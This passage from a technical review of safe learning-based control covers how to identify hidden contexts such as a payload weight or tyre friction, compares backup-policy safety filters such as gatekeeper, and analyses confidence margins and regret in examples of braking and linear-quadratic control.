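With a corrected error bound, the theorem states that a run is safe with probability at least

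(1 − δ_safe) · p_safe · (1 − δ_class) · (1 − δ_MMD).

The factors account for the possibility of an unsafe gain, an accepted label that is wrong, a failure of the classifier's error bound and a misidentified context. If the controller identifies the context with a chirp, the guarantee depends only on δ_safe and δ_MMD. The table gives the guarantee for several settings in which the three error levels are equal.

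| p_safe | Each error level | Guarantee with a photograph | Guarantee with a chirp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% | 69% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 1% | 78% | 98% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 92% | 98% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 98.7% | 99.8% |

The first row uses the threshold from the experiments. A guarantee of 69% would permit 31 crashes in 100 runs, too many for an expensive machine. The guarantee with a photograph can never exceed p_safe, because p_safe multiplies everything else. Raising the threshold improves the guarantee, but fewer photographs pass.

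The guarantee is also weaker than uniform safety. Suppose the two sealed boxes still look identical, but nine out of ten are light. With enough training data, the lower bound for the light box approaches 0.9 and passes the threshold of 0.8, so the controller treats every box as light. It is right 90% of the time, which satisfies the theorem's guarantee, but if the gain for a light box makes the machine fail with a heavy one, every run with a heavy box fails. Identification by chirp doesn't have this defect, because its error limit applies in each context. A designer who needs uniform safety could use the photograph to select only among gains that are safe in every context that could produce it.

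A wrong label can also cause harm in later runs. If the controller mistakes weight one for weight two, SafeOpt stores the result of that run under weight two. Its bounds for weight two may then be wrong, even when the controller later identifies the weight correctly. The classifier's bound is meant to account for wrong labels, but SafeOpt's bounds are not. The proof takes SafeOpt's guarantee from a theorem that assumes every context is correct, and it allows for an error only in the current context. If each label has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that 20 labels in a row are right is 36%.

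The symbol δ_safe also covers the risk that the starting gain is unsafe in some context and the risk that SafeOpt's bounds fail. If each has a probability of 5%, the guarantee in the first row falls from 69% to 65%.

### Results on the real and the simulated pendulum

In the hardware test, a random number generator selected before each run whether the pole would carry the first weight, the second weight or no weight. SafeOpt tuned only the gain that multiplies the pole's angle, and the other three gains stayed fixed. Baumann and Schön thinned the recordings to every 50th sample, because the MMD between two recordings of the same context was reliably low at longer spacings. They collected 312 photographs. The pole never fell, and every identification by chirp was correct.

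If each photograph belongs to a separate run, the 3/n rule from an earlier section puts the risk per run below about 1%. This figure is rough because SafeOpt kept changing the gain and the runs were not independent. The classifier made a few mistakes, mostly when it had little training data, and its bounds were wide in those cases. With all 312 photographs, it could recognise weight two with over 70% confidence. The threshold was 80%, so photographs probably replaced few chirps on the real pendulum. The hardware test is therefore mostly evidence about identification by chirp.

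The simulation replaced the camera with a reading of the weight's height, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Each SafeOpt run lasted as long as an identification experiment. The results after 1,000 SafeOpt runs were as follows:

| | Experiment time | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, ignoring the context | 3.5 hours | 55 |
| Identification before every run | 6.9 hours | 0 |
| Classifier first, identification if needed | Somewhat less than 6.9 hours | 0 |

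The time saved should grow in longer tests, because the classifier needs a while to become useful.

SafeOpt without the context is a weak baseline. It treats results from different weights as measurements of a single function, which violates its assumptions, so failures are expected. A more informative baseline would search for one gain that is safe with every weight. Such a gain needs no identification, so comparing its performance with that of the full procedure would show how much identification helps.

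Baumann and Schön also tested the threshold in five simulated contexts, with the weights at heights of 1, 2, 2.5, 2.75 and 2.875. They ran 2,000 experiments for each value of p_safe from 0.5 to 0.9. Raising the threshold reduced the number of accepted labels and the number of wrong ones. The classifier made no mistakes on the contexts that were far apart, even at 0.5. At a height of 2.75, it rarely passed the threshold and was often wrong when it did.

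The noise explains most of this. The heights 2.75 and 2.875 differ by only 1.25 standard deviations of the noise. If all five heights are equally common, picking the nearest height makes the fewest mistakes overall, but it still mislabels a weight at 2.75 about 37% of the time. No classifier can recover information that the reading doesn't contain, so the controller needs the chirp here.

Real photographs require a lot of training data. Baumann and Schön tested their bounds on pictures of ten German traffic signs, assuming that all the training labels were correct. After 1,000 training pictures, the lower bound barely reached 50% for only one sign. After 10,000, the classifier could identify two more signs with confidence. A robot that labeled each of 10,000 photographs with a 12.5-second chirp would need about 35 hours.

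### Whether the chirp itself is safe

Baumann and Schön assume a set of gains that is safe in every context, but the identification experiment runs those gains with a chirp added. The constraint function g_i(a, c) describes a run with gains a and nothing added, so the assumption doesn't cover the chirp. The theorem doesn't cover it either, because its proof bounds the probability that the SafeOpt run is safe and leaves out the identification experiment before it.

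This gap matters in practice because the weight shifts the pendulum's resonance, so a chirp that is harmless with a bare pole could topple a loaded one. The amplitude bound from an earlier section would prevent this, but it requires the designer to know how each context responds to a pulse. Part of the method's appeal is that it works without such a model.

A simple fix is to make the stronger assumption that the gains are safe in every context while this particular chirp is running. The designer could support this assumption for the available weights by testing them with a gradually increasing amplitude. For an untested weight, the designer would have to rely on physics or on a limit to how heavy it can be.

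### The gap between the guarantee and the results

Baumann and Schön calculated that the 2,500 samples they collected meet Proposition 1's requirement for distinguishing weight two from weight one and from the bare pole. To guarantee that the test can distinguish weight one from the bare pole, they would have needed about 350,000 samples, or 29 minutes of recording, although 2,500 were enough in practice.

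The paper's calculation seems to include every recorded sample, although thinning leaves only 50 of the 2,500. With a kernel that never exceeds 1, 50 samples are too few for the guarantee to cover any pair of contexts. If the figure of 350,000 refers to points after thinning, the recording would take 24 hours.

The success in practice is less surprising because Proposition 1 is conservative. For an error probability of 5% and the same kind of kernel, 350,000 points correspond to a squared MMD of about 0.036. The older bound from the previous section requires only a few thousand points to detect a difference of that size. The pendulum's recordings may also be much easier to tell apart than the worst case that both bounds cover.

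### Later work

*A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test* (Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to compare recordings without thinning them. The test compares the distributions of an output for given inputs and doesn't require independent data. For a machine, the inputs could be the current state and command, and the output the next state. The test would then use the order of the samples, which thinning discards.

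Two papers co-written by Baumann and Schön address SafeOpt's need for a known norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from data, with statistical guarantees, and tests its algorithm on a real inverted pendulum. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the norm altogether. The designer instead supplies a random model that can generate functions like the unknown one. The computer draws many such functions that fit the data and uses their highest and lowest values as the bounds. The method tuned two gains of a real Furuta pendulum in 20 runs without a violation, and the pendulum oscillated much less at the end. The guarantee applies to each run separately, at a level of 90% in this experiment, so it would have allowed about two violations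 in 20 runs. It also depends on the random model being right.

Neither of these papers deals with a hidden context. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes safe learning with contexts as a procedure in which the environment first reveals the context and the algorithm then computes the safe set for it. Baumann and Schön set out to remove the assumption that the environment reveals the context.

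*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) infers hidden dynamics by adapting a model learned from earlier data to the current machine. The method then blocks actions that the model's uncertainty makes too risky. In simulations, it reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The theory bounds the average rate of safety costs, which is weaker than a limit on the risk of any violation. The researchers have not tried the method on hardware.

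One criticism of this approach's starting point comes from *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025), which calls it unrealistic to assume a single action that is safe in every context and suggests assuming a known safe action for each context instead. That works only if the controller can observe the context, so it does not help when the weight is unknown. A feedback policy partly answers the criticism because it adjusts its commands to the state. The same gains can push a heavy pole harder than a light one because the heavy pole leans further.

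## Informative manoeuvres with a verified return to the safe policy

Hard cornering reveals more about tyre friction than small steering movements do, but it also takes a car closer to a skid. The earlier bound on the probing signal rules out hard cornering, because that bound has to cover the most harmful sequence of values the probe could take. A planned manoeuvre is a single known sequence, so the controller can predict where it leads and go ahead only if the safe policy can take over at the end and bring the car back.

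### The check before each manoeuvre

Suppose the manoeuvre lasts for a time T_S and the safe policy then runs for a time T_B. As before, C is the set of permitted states and S₀ is the terminal set, in which the safe policy can keep the system indefinitely. The controller checks the manoeuvre in advance:

1. Measure the state and predict the path under the manoeuvre for a time T_S.
2. From the predicted end point, predict the path under the safe policy for a further time T_B.
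3. Reject the manoeuvre if any state on the combined path lies outside C.
4. Reject it if the path doesn't end in S₀.
5. If the path passes, commit to all of it, including the return. If it fails, carry on with the plan committed earlier, which has a return of its own.

Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, prove that a plan that passes verification is safe for all future time, even though the prediction stops at T_S + T_B. This is because the system is in S₀ by then, and the safe policy keeps it there. The controller needs one valid plan to start with. If the system starts inside S₀, running the safe policy is such a plan.

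The trolley from the earlier section is at rest 1.2 metres from the wall, with the firm controller as its safe policy. One push of u = 1 gives the trolley a speed of 1. The firm controller then lets it travel 1 metre and brings it back, so the check accepts the push. Two such pushes in a row would leave the trolley 1 metre from its starting point with a speed of 2. It would hit the wall one step later whatever the safe policy did, so the check rejects the double push before the motor moves.

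### Three safety filters

A safety filter changes the commands that a task controller proposes, if necessary. Kim and colleagues compare three filters that rely on a safe policy. In an identification experiment, the informative manoeuvre would supply the proposed commands.

At every update, model predictive shielding predicts the path the system would take under one step of the proposed commands followed by the safe policy. It allows the step if that path passes the safety check. Otherwise, the safe policy takes over immediately.

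The gatekeeper filter tries many switching times, up to a horizon T_H, and chooses the latest valid one. It lets the proposed commands run if any switching time above zero is valid. The search is fast because it covers only a single number. Agrawal and Panagou applied the filter to aircraft flying in formation around obstacles, and found close-to-optimal paths in 1% of the time a general-purpose optimiser needed.

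A backup control barrier function adjusts the command instead of accepting or rejecting it. Let h_C and h_S be functions that are positive inside C and S₀ and negative outside, and let φ_τ(x) be the state that the safe policy reaches from x after a time τ. The smallest margin on the predicted return is

h(x) = min{ h_S(φ_{T_B}(x)), min h_C(φ_τ(x)) for τ from 0 to T_B }.

This is zero or more exactly when x is in the recoverable set. The filter picks the command closest to the proposed one for which every margin m on the predicted return satisfies

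dm/dt + α(m) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. With α(m) = 2m, a margin of 0.5 metres may shrink by at most 1 metre per second, and a margin of 0.1 metres by at most 0.2. The safe policy never has to run, because the filter uses it only to calculate the margins.

Kim and colleagues compare the filters by the states in which each leaves the proposed command unchanged. Gatekeeper leaves the command unchanged wherever model predictive shielding does, provided that its horizon is at least one step. It also leaves the command unchanged throughout the interior of the region where the barrier function makes no change, but may change it on the edge of that region.

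The trolley example shows how gatekeeper can permit more plans than model predictive shielding. Suppose the safe policy is now the gentle controller, which can recover the trolley at the stopping point only if its speed is at most 0.8. The trolley starts 1 metre before that point, moving at a speed of 1. The proposed plan is to coast for one step, brake with u = −1, and stay at 1 metre. After one step the trolley is at the stopping point, still at a speed of 1. This is too fast for the gentle controller, so model predictive shielding rejects the plan. After two steps the trolley is at rest at 1 metre and the gentle controller can take over, so gatekeeper accepts the plan.

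The drawback of this freedom is that the safe policy can't keep the trolley safe between the two steps, so safety depends on the braking command arriving as planned. With model predictive shielding, the safe policy can always take over at the next update. An engineer who doesn't trust the task controller to carry out its own plan should store the verified commands and replay them, or use the stricter filter.

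The difference was large in simulation. The first test used the corridor described earlier, with the moving obstacle and the side pocket, and the second used a car on a five-lane road. The table gives averages over five trials.

| | Proposed command kept, corridor | Reached the goal, corridor | Proposed command kept, road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
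| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

The percentages somewhat understate what the barrier function allows, since a slight adjustment counts as an intervention just as a complete takeover does. Even a slight adjustment matters in an experiment, though, because it can trim the part of a manoeuvre that would have revealed the most about the context.

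On the road, the car's own lane was clear, so staying in it was harmless. The car's safe policy was to move to an empty lane further over, but another vehicle occupied the lane in between. The two stricter filters still triggered the lane change, because they measured safety by whether the lane change was possible. Kim and colleagues call this "safety evaluation on backup", and all three filters have the problem to some degree. Gatekeeper reduces it by checking further ahead, but it still rejects a harmless plan if there is no moment within its horizon when the safe policy can take over. With a short horizon or widely spaced switching times, it behaves much like model predictive shielding.

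### Training an additional backup policy

A weak safe policy makes any of these filters overcautious, and a better one is hard to design by hand. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Rabiee and Safari (2025) train a neural network as an additional backup policy. Their method, RLBUS (reinforcement learning backup shield), starts with hand-designed policies, each of which can keep the system in a small verified set. A state is usable if at least one policy can bring the system from there into a verified set without a safety violation. The usable region combines the states from which each policy can do this, so adding a policy can enlarge the region but never shrink it.

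The network can be useless at first without causing harm, because the filter simulates the network's path from the current state, and a path that fails adds nothing to the usable region. Inside the verified sets, the hand-designed policies still control the system, with a smooth transition at the edges, so the network can't undo the invariance on which long-term safety depends. A computer can check a simulated path only at separate moments, so Rabiee and Safari add a margin to cover the gaps. The margin is the product of half the time between checks, the greatest speed at which the state can change, and the greatest rate at which h_C changes with the state.

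During training, the reward at every point on a simulated return is the smallest margin on that return, so the network learns to keep that margin large. The training data also includes the simulations of the hand-designed policies, which require no extra computation because the filter has to run them anyway.

Rabiee and Safari tested this on a simulated pendulum with limited torque. The two hand-designed policies could hold it upright or at 90 degrees, but the task was to hold it at 46 degrees, outside the region where either could guarantee safety. An ordinary learning algorithm violated the limits several times during training. A filter based on the two policies alone had no violations, but the pendulum could not reach the target. RLBUS also had no violations, and as the network improved, the usable region grew to include the target and the rewards rose above those of the two-policy filter.

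These simulated returns use exact equations for the pendulum. If the pendulum carries an unknown weight, a return that works with one weight could fail with another, so the enlarged region may not be safe for every weight.

### Checking the return in every remaining context

When the context is unknown, the controller has to repeat the check for every context still possible, assuming the same context for the manoeuvre and the return. A manoeuvre is acceptable only if it passes every check.

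Suppose the trolley's motor is at either full or half strength, and the firm controller is again the safe policy. A push of u = 1.2 from rest gives a speed of 1.2 at full strength and 0.6 at half strength. The firm controller can recover from speeds of up to 1.2 and 0.73 respectively, so the push is safe in both cases. Without noise, the speed after one step is enough to identify the motor's strength.

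The earlier rule, which intersects the recoverable sets of all contexts, would limit the speed, and therefore the push, to 0.73. That rule is right when the controller knows only the current state. It is too strict here because the trolley can reach a speed of 1.2 only if the motor is at full strength, in which case it can also brake hard enough to recover.

A controller can check a short list of contexts one at a time. If the context is a drag or friction coefficient that may take any value in a range, the controller has to either calculate an outer bound on all the possible paths or test a sample of values and accept some risk.

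### How Dual-gatekeeper chooses a manoeuvre

Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, extended gatekeeper to systems with unknown parameters. Naveed and colleagues developed the method further in 2026 under the name Dual-gatekeeper. It keeps the unknown parameters θ in the shrinking box described earlier, under the same assumptions. At each planning time, the 2026 version does the following:

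1. Plan the mission using the midpoint of the box as an estimate of θ, and construct a backup policy from this plan.
2. For several durations, T_c, 2T_c and so on, plan an informative manoeuvre and pair it with a backup policy.
3. Discard every pair in which either policy fails the safety check.
4. Discard every pair whose manoeuvre would exceed the exploration budget.
5. Carry out the remaining manoeuvre with the best score. If none remains, follow a verified backup policy, or the previous plan if there is no new one.
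6. Shrink the box by set-membership identification and plan again.

The manoeuvre in the second step minimises

∫ ℓ dt − γ·log det(G + κI), with G = ∫ ΦᵀWΦ dt.

The first term is the ordinary mission cost, such as control effort and distance from the goal. The regressor Φ describes how strongly each unknown parameter affects the motion at a given moment, and W is a weighting matrix. Each eigenvalue of G measures how much the path would reveal about one combination of parameters. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so a path that reveals almost nothing about one combination scores badly even if it reveals a lot about the others. The small constant κ keeps the logarithm finite, and γ sets the weight of information relative to cost.

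For a quadrotor with one unknown drag coefficient, Φ is proportional to the square of the speed, so G grows with the fourth power of the speed. Flying twice as fast yields 16 times as much information per second, so an informative manoeuvre in this case is largely a fast one.

The fifth step scores a manoeuvre of duration T by the predicted fall in the average width of the box, multiplied by exp(−λT). The discount favours manoeuvres that shrink the box sooner, since all later planning can then use the smaller box.

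Naveed and colleagues predict the new width in two ways. The first is to simulate the manoeuvre with many random parameters and disturbances, shrinking the box in each simulation. The second is to use a formula, without simulation. With a single parameter, errors of at most ε and an integrated regressor of size F, one measurement leaves a range of at most 2ε/F, as in the earlier example. The formula gives 4ε/F because it allows a difference of 2ε/F on either side of the true value. It may therefore undervalue a good manoeuvre, but this affects only the choice between manoeuvres, not their safety.

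The budget rule compares the predicted cost of each manoeuvre, J_I, with that of its paired backup over the same period, J_B. The manoeuvre uses up max(0, J_I − J_B) of the budget, and the running total may never exceed the budget. This limits the predicted cost of exploring, but the actual cost depends on the unknown parameters. The 2025 version instead limited the total cost of the mission, and its proof had to assume that a smaller box never raises the cost of the backup plan.

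Both versions plan the informative path without accounting for safety, so the check may reject most of the manoeuvres in tight spaces. Naveed and colleagues intend to build safety into the planning.

### What exploration gained in flight and on the track

The 2025 paper tested the method on simulated quadrotors. With one unknown drag coefficient, the flight's cost was 82.5% of that of a robust plan without learning, and the coefficient's range narrowed by 88%. With two unknown coefficients, the cost was 81.3% and the ranges narrowed by 34% and 89%. The second flight took place in a narrow corridor, where many informative manoeuvres failed the check. The only baseline did not use learning, so these tests couldn't show whether planned exploration is better than learning from ordinary flight.

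The 2026 paper makes that comparison in simulation, using a quadrotor whose drag coefficient could lie between 0 and 1, flown through three obstacle courses, and a racing car whose tyre-road friction could lie between 0.45 and 1.05. The "passive" method updates the box from ordinary operation but never explores on purpose. The "weighted" method always includes the information term in the mission's objective. The table gives times in seconds.

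| | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Racing lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 18.68 | 16.00 | 15.94 | 244.85 |
| Passive | 10.78 | 11.76 | 11.70 | 77.10 |
| Weighted | 13.98 | 11.96 | 11.92 | 77.90 |
| Dual-gatekeeper | 9.96 | 11.64 | 11.54 | 76.40 |

Dual-gatekeeper was the fastest every time, but nearly all of the gain came from learning itself rather than from planned exploration. Passive learning cut the lap time by about 168 seconds, and planned exploration cut it by another 0.7 seconds. In the flights, exploration reduced the time by a further 8% on the first course and about 1% on the other two. The paper doesn't report the spread of these times, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

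Passive learning did so well because these missions already excite the system. A fast flight reveals drag and a racing lap reveals friction, and the passive method narrowed the parameter's range by at least 98% in every test. Planned exploration should matter more where ordinary operation does not reveal the context, as in the electrolysis process described earlier, but neither paper tests such a case.

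The results are stronger evidence against exploring all the time. The weighted method narrowed the range slightly more than Dual-gatekeeper in every test but finished later. On the track it spent between 71 and 76 seconds on informative driving, depending on the weight, while Dual-gatekeeper spent 10.5. Dual-gatekeeper used only 0.66 of its 8 budget units on the track and even smaller fractions of the budget in the flights, so the limit can't explain why it explored so little.

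### Safe for every value, or for a random one

The two 2026 experiments have different safety guarantees, and the quadrotor's is deterministic. The planner surrounds each path with a tube containing every state the quadrotor could reach for any drag coefficient in the box and any permitted disturbance. A manoeuvre passes if its whole tube avoids the obstacles, its planned commands leave room for corrections, and its tube fits inside the backup plan's tube at the switching time.

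The last condition fixes a gap in the 2025 version, which required only that the centre lines of the two paths meet. The actual quadrotor may be far enough from the centre line to be outside the backup tube at that moment, in which case the backup policy is not guaranteed to recover it. With the added condition, Naveed and colleagues prove that the quadrotor stays within its limits for the whole mission. The proof assumes that the starting box and the disturbance bound are correct, and that a feasible backup plan exists at every planning time.

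The racing car's guarantee comes from sampling. Its fallback policy slowly follows the centre line of the track. For each candidate policy, the computer draws 1,000 random combinations of friction and disturbances, simulates the candidate followed by the fallback under each one, and counts the failures. A standard statistical formula turns the count into an upper bound on the probability of failure. The candidate passes if this bound is no higher than a tolerance, which was 5% in the lap tests. Up to 64 policies may need testing at each decision, so each test uses a stricter confidence level to keep the chance that any bound is too low below 5%. With no failures in 1,000 simulations, the upper bound is 0.71%.

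This guarantee is much weaker because it covers only one decision at a time. If each decision independently had the maximum allowed 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would exceed 50% after 14 decisions. The simulations also check the limits only at discrete times, without the extra margin that RLBUS adds to cover the time between checks.

The most serious weakness is that the 5% is an average over friction values. A manoeuvre that fails only in the lowest 4% of the remaining range can pass, even though it fails every time if the true friction lies there. This is the icy-road problem from the section on safe policies, so the racing car's guarantee is weaker than uniform safety.

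In one of their tests, Naveed and colleagues set the true friction to 0.45, the bottom of the range. After 0.3 seconds of driving, the range had narrowed to between 0.45 and 0.58. They then made the same decision with three different tolerances and simulated the next eight seconds.

| Tolerance | Failures in 1,000 simulations | Upper bound | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.71% | No violation |
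| 5% | 22 | 4.08% | Exceeded the tyre-force limit |
| 10% | 66 | 9.45% | Exceeded the tyre-force limit |

The paper points out that violations are consistent with a tolerance above zero. But two violations in two runs would be surprising if the risks were about 2% and 7%. They would be less surprising if most of the failures among the 1,000 simulations occurred at the lowest friction, which was the true value here. A designer could guard against this by running a separate set of simulations at each of several friction values, including the lowest, and requiring every set to pass.

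### Exploring unknown dynamics without resets

Dual-gatekeeper needs equations that are known except for a few numbers, and it doesn't guarantee that it will learn those numbers. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) presents SageDynX, which has neither limitation. The whole function that gives the next state may be unknown. SageDynX uses a Gaussian process, the statistical model that SafeOpt also uses, to compute upper and lower bounds on this function, and it treats every function between the bounds as a possible model.

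Each plan must start and end in a known safe set and be safe under every possible model. Under at least one of these models, it must pass through a state and input where the bounds are still far apart. This last requirement is optimistic because the true system may never reach that informative state.

If the system follows the predicted path, it reaches the informative state and the controller gets its measurement. If it strays far from the path, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the data from that part of the path improve the model. Prajapat and colleagues use this to prove that, with high probability, the controller learns the dynamics to a chosen tolerance in finite time without breaking a limit. It learns in a single run, so the machine doesn't have to be returned to its starting state between experiments.

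The smallest usable tolerance depends on the noise and on how quickly errors grow. If the effect of an error can grow by 20% per step, an error of 0.01 at every step can add up to a deviation of 1.9 after 20 steps. Only a deviation larger than 1.9 would then prove that the model was off by more than 0.01 at some step. The guaranteed accuracy may therefore be poor for an unstable machine and a long plan, even if the model is much more accurate in practice.

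The guarantee also covers only policies that the controller can reach from its initial safe policies through a continuous series of safe policies. SafeOpt has the same limitation, and both SafeOpt and SageDynX need a bound on the norm of the unknown function.

A second version of the algorithm, for tasks with a reward, learns the dynamics only as far as the task requires. Prajapat and colleagues demonstrated it on car racing and on drone flight with aerodynamic effects. It suits problems where the designer can't write down what the context changes. When the context is a single friction coefficient in a known equation, Dual-gatekeeper can work with a set of parameter values, which is far smaller than a set of functions.

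### Exploring only when the safety filter fails

*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) uses no safe policy. The designer supplies a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set, and assumes that some command always keeps h from falling too fast, with a margin of ε. The controller doesn't know which command that is, because the dynamics are unknown.

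A Gaussian process gives a lower and an upper bound on the rate of change of h for each command. As long as some command is safe according to its lower bound, the filter picks the one closest to what the task controller proposes. When no command is about to qualify any longer, the algorithm starts to explore:

1. Choose the command with the highest upper bound, which is the one that could turn out to be the safest.
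2. Apply it for a short time Δt and measure how the state changes.
3. Update the model, and return to normal operation if a command now qualifies. Otherwise, repeat.

This is a bandit algorithm, which learns which of several options is best by trying them. Here the reward is safety, so the controller learns mostly about the commands that might keep the system safe.

The method works because h can fall only at a limited speed. Capone and colleagues prove that a finite number of measurements is enough to find a safe command. If the measurements come quickly enough, they all fit into the time before the system could reach the boundary, and the system stays safe with high probability. (The theorem as printed sets a minimum for Δt, but the explanation and the simulations call for a maximum.)

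A brief test of the motor can avoid a difficulty described in an earlier section. When the trolley's motor may be wired backwards, no single policy can stop a moving trolley in both cases. A controller that can test the motor for a thousandth of a second and then reverse the command doesn't need such a policy, because a wrong command hardly changes the speed in so short a time. The trolley in the earlier section could not do this because it could change its command only once per step and would hit the wall after two steps.

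In simulation, the method started with no model of how the commands affect the system, only ten data points for tuning the Gaussian process. A car's cruise control no longer had to explore after about 6 seconds, and a quadrotor after about 2. Neither left its safe set in these runs. Over 100 runs at each of several sampling rates, the method failed less often than random exploration, but both failed at low sampling rates.

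The successful runs sampled every hundred-thousandth of a second. The delivery robot described earlier updated its commands every twentieth of a second, 5,000 times less often, and its response lagged behind its commands. On a machine like that, a single wrong command could use up the margin before the first measurement arrived, so the designer would still need a safe policy.

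## When the data justify leaving the safe policy

An identification experiment usually leaves some uncertainty in the estimate of the context, and the controller must then decide how boldly to act. Saligrama gives an example in which acting on the best estimate causes a crash half the time, however much data went into the estimate.

### Why a good estimate is not enough

In each run, a vehicle enters at speed v, at a distance D from a wall, and brakes as hard as it can. The context is its deceleration under full braking, θ, which lies in a known range and is the same in every run. The vehicle stops after a distance v²/(2θ), so the fastest safe entry speed is √(2Dθ). The reward for a run is the entry speed, so an oracle that knows θ would always enter at √(2Dθ). Each run gives the controller one measurement of θ, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

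After n runs the controller averages its measurements to get an estimate θ̂. If the vehicle then enters at √(2Dθ̂), it needs a distance of D·θ̂/θ to stop, so it hits the wall whenever θ̂ is greater than θ. The noise is symmetric, so this happens with probability ½ for every n. More runs bring θ̂ closer to θ, which reduces the impact speed but not the probability of a collision. If the controller overestimates θ by 3%, the vehicle still reaches the wall at 17% of its entry speed.

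The risk also builds up over successive runs. Saligrama gives an exact formula for the probability that a controller has hit the wall if it enters cautiously once and then acts on its running average. This probability is 50% by the second run, 82% by the eleventh and 94% by the 101st.

The estimate is unbiased, but the best entry speed lies exactly on the safety limit, so an error in one direction reduces speed slightly and an equal error in the other causes a crash.

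The remedy is to subtract a margin m from the estimate. The vehicle then hits the wall only if θ̂ exceeds θ by more than m. The error of the average is Gaussian with standard deviation σ/√n, so the probability of a collision is 1 − Φ(m·√n/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. To keep this at or below δ, the controller needs

m ≥ σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)/√n.

With σ = 0.3, n = 100 and δ = 0.001, Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09 and the margin is about 0.093. If D and θ are both 1, the vehicle typically enters about 5% more slowly than the oracle. Halving the margin would take four times as many runs.

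### A margin that holds for every run

This margin limits the risk of a single run. A controller that recalculated it before each of 5,000 runs would still hit the wall about five times on average. Over an unlimited number of runs, a collision would be certain, because a running average eventually differs from the true value by more than any fixed multiple of σ/√n.

Saligrama therefore uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain θ at the same time with probability at least 1 − δ. It rests on Ville's inequality, like the earlier rule for dropping contexts, but applies it to an average of likelihood ratios over many alternative values of θ. In the braking example, with the settings of the paper's simulation, this gives a margin of

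b(n) = (σ/n)·√(2(n + 1)·ln(√(n + 1)/δ)).

For n = 100 and δ = 0.001, the margin is 0.129 instead of 0.093, so protection over all runs requires a margin about 40% larger.

The lower-confidence rule sets the entry speed for the first run to the speed that is safe for the smallest possible θ. Before each later run, it subtracts b(n) from the estimate of θ and sets the entry speed to suit either the result or the smallest possible θ, whichever is larger. SafeOpt, which tuned the pendulum's gain, uses lower confidence bounds in much the same way.

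In the simulation, θ was 1, D was 1 and σ was 0.3. θ could have been anything from 0.5 to 1.5. The controller had to survive 5,000 runs with a total risk of one in 25 million. The table gives the margin and entry speed when the average of the measurements is exactly right.

| Runs completed | Margin | Entry speed | Share of the oracle's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.19 | 1.27 | 90% |
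| 1,000 | 0.061 | 1.37 | 97% |
| 5,000 | 0.028 | 1.39 | 99% |

For roughly the first 15 runs, the margin is so large that the vehicle stays at its lowest speed. None of the 20,000 simulated sequences contained a collision, though the guarantee comes from the proof.

Regret here is the total shortfall in entry speed relative to the oracle over T runs. The margin shrinks roughly as √(log T/n), and the loss in speed is at most proportional to the margin. Summing 1/√n over T runs gives about 2√T, so the regret is of order √(T log T). With the simulation's settings, the regret is roughly 190 over 5,000 runs, compared with about 2,070 for a controller that always enters at the lowest speed.

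The result depends on some favourable features of the example. Braking is both the safe manoeuvre and the informative one, so the controller needs no separate probe. The vehicle returns to the same start after each run, and the context is a single number for which a lower value always calls for more caution. With several unknown parameters, the values that call for more caution may differ from one decision to the next.

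### Learned gains in linear-quadratic control

In many control problems, a small error does not make the cost jump. In the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), for example, the dynamics are linear and the cost at each step is quadratic in the state and the input. If the dynamics are known, a standard calculation gives the best feedback gain. The cost has a smooth minimum at that gain, so an error of ε in either direction adds a cost of order ε². Once the estimate is good, the controller can use it without a safety margin.

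Early estimates are the most dangerous to act on because they are the most likely to mistake one context for another. In the first section's table, the gain that is ideal in context A makes the state grow without bound in context B. Most LQR methods therefore collect their first data under a known stabilising gain.

Added noise makes those data informative, but it has a price. In context A with its ideal gain of −1.2, the feedback cancels the old state entirely and the next state is η + w. The average of x² rises from σ² to σ² + s², where s² is the power of the probe. The extra cost over T steps is s²·T. Constants aside, the squared error of the learned gain is about 1/(s²T), and paying for that error over T steps costs about 1/s². The sum

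s²·T + 1/s²

is smallest when s² = 1/√T, and it is then 2√T. Over a million steps, for example, the best probe has a power of 0.001, and the average loss per step is 0.002.

*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) concerns this scheme of acting on the estimate and adding noise, and concludes that more elaborate exploration can't improve on it in general. *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) had noted that optimistic methods, which act as if the most favourable plausible model were true, also reach a regret of order √T. But they require solving a nonconvex optimisation problem for which nobody had a provably efficient method.

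Both problems lead to a regret of about √T, for different reasons. In the braking example, the controller gets information without having to explore, but the safety margin reduces speed in proportion to its size. In LQR, the loss is quadratic, so small errors add little regret, but the controller has to add noise to get information. When the loss is quadratic and no exploration is needed, Saligrama's theorem gives a regret of order (log T)², which is far smaller. Vignola and colleagues reach a similarly slow growth in a special class of LQR problems they call degenerate. Their controller incurs a fixed amount of regret at each step of an initial noisy phase. If it has to return to the original gain, it incurs a fixed amount at every remaining step, so the expected regret stays small only if such returns are very rare.

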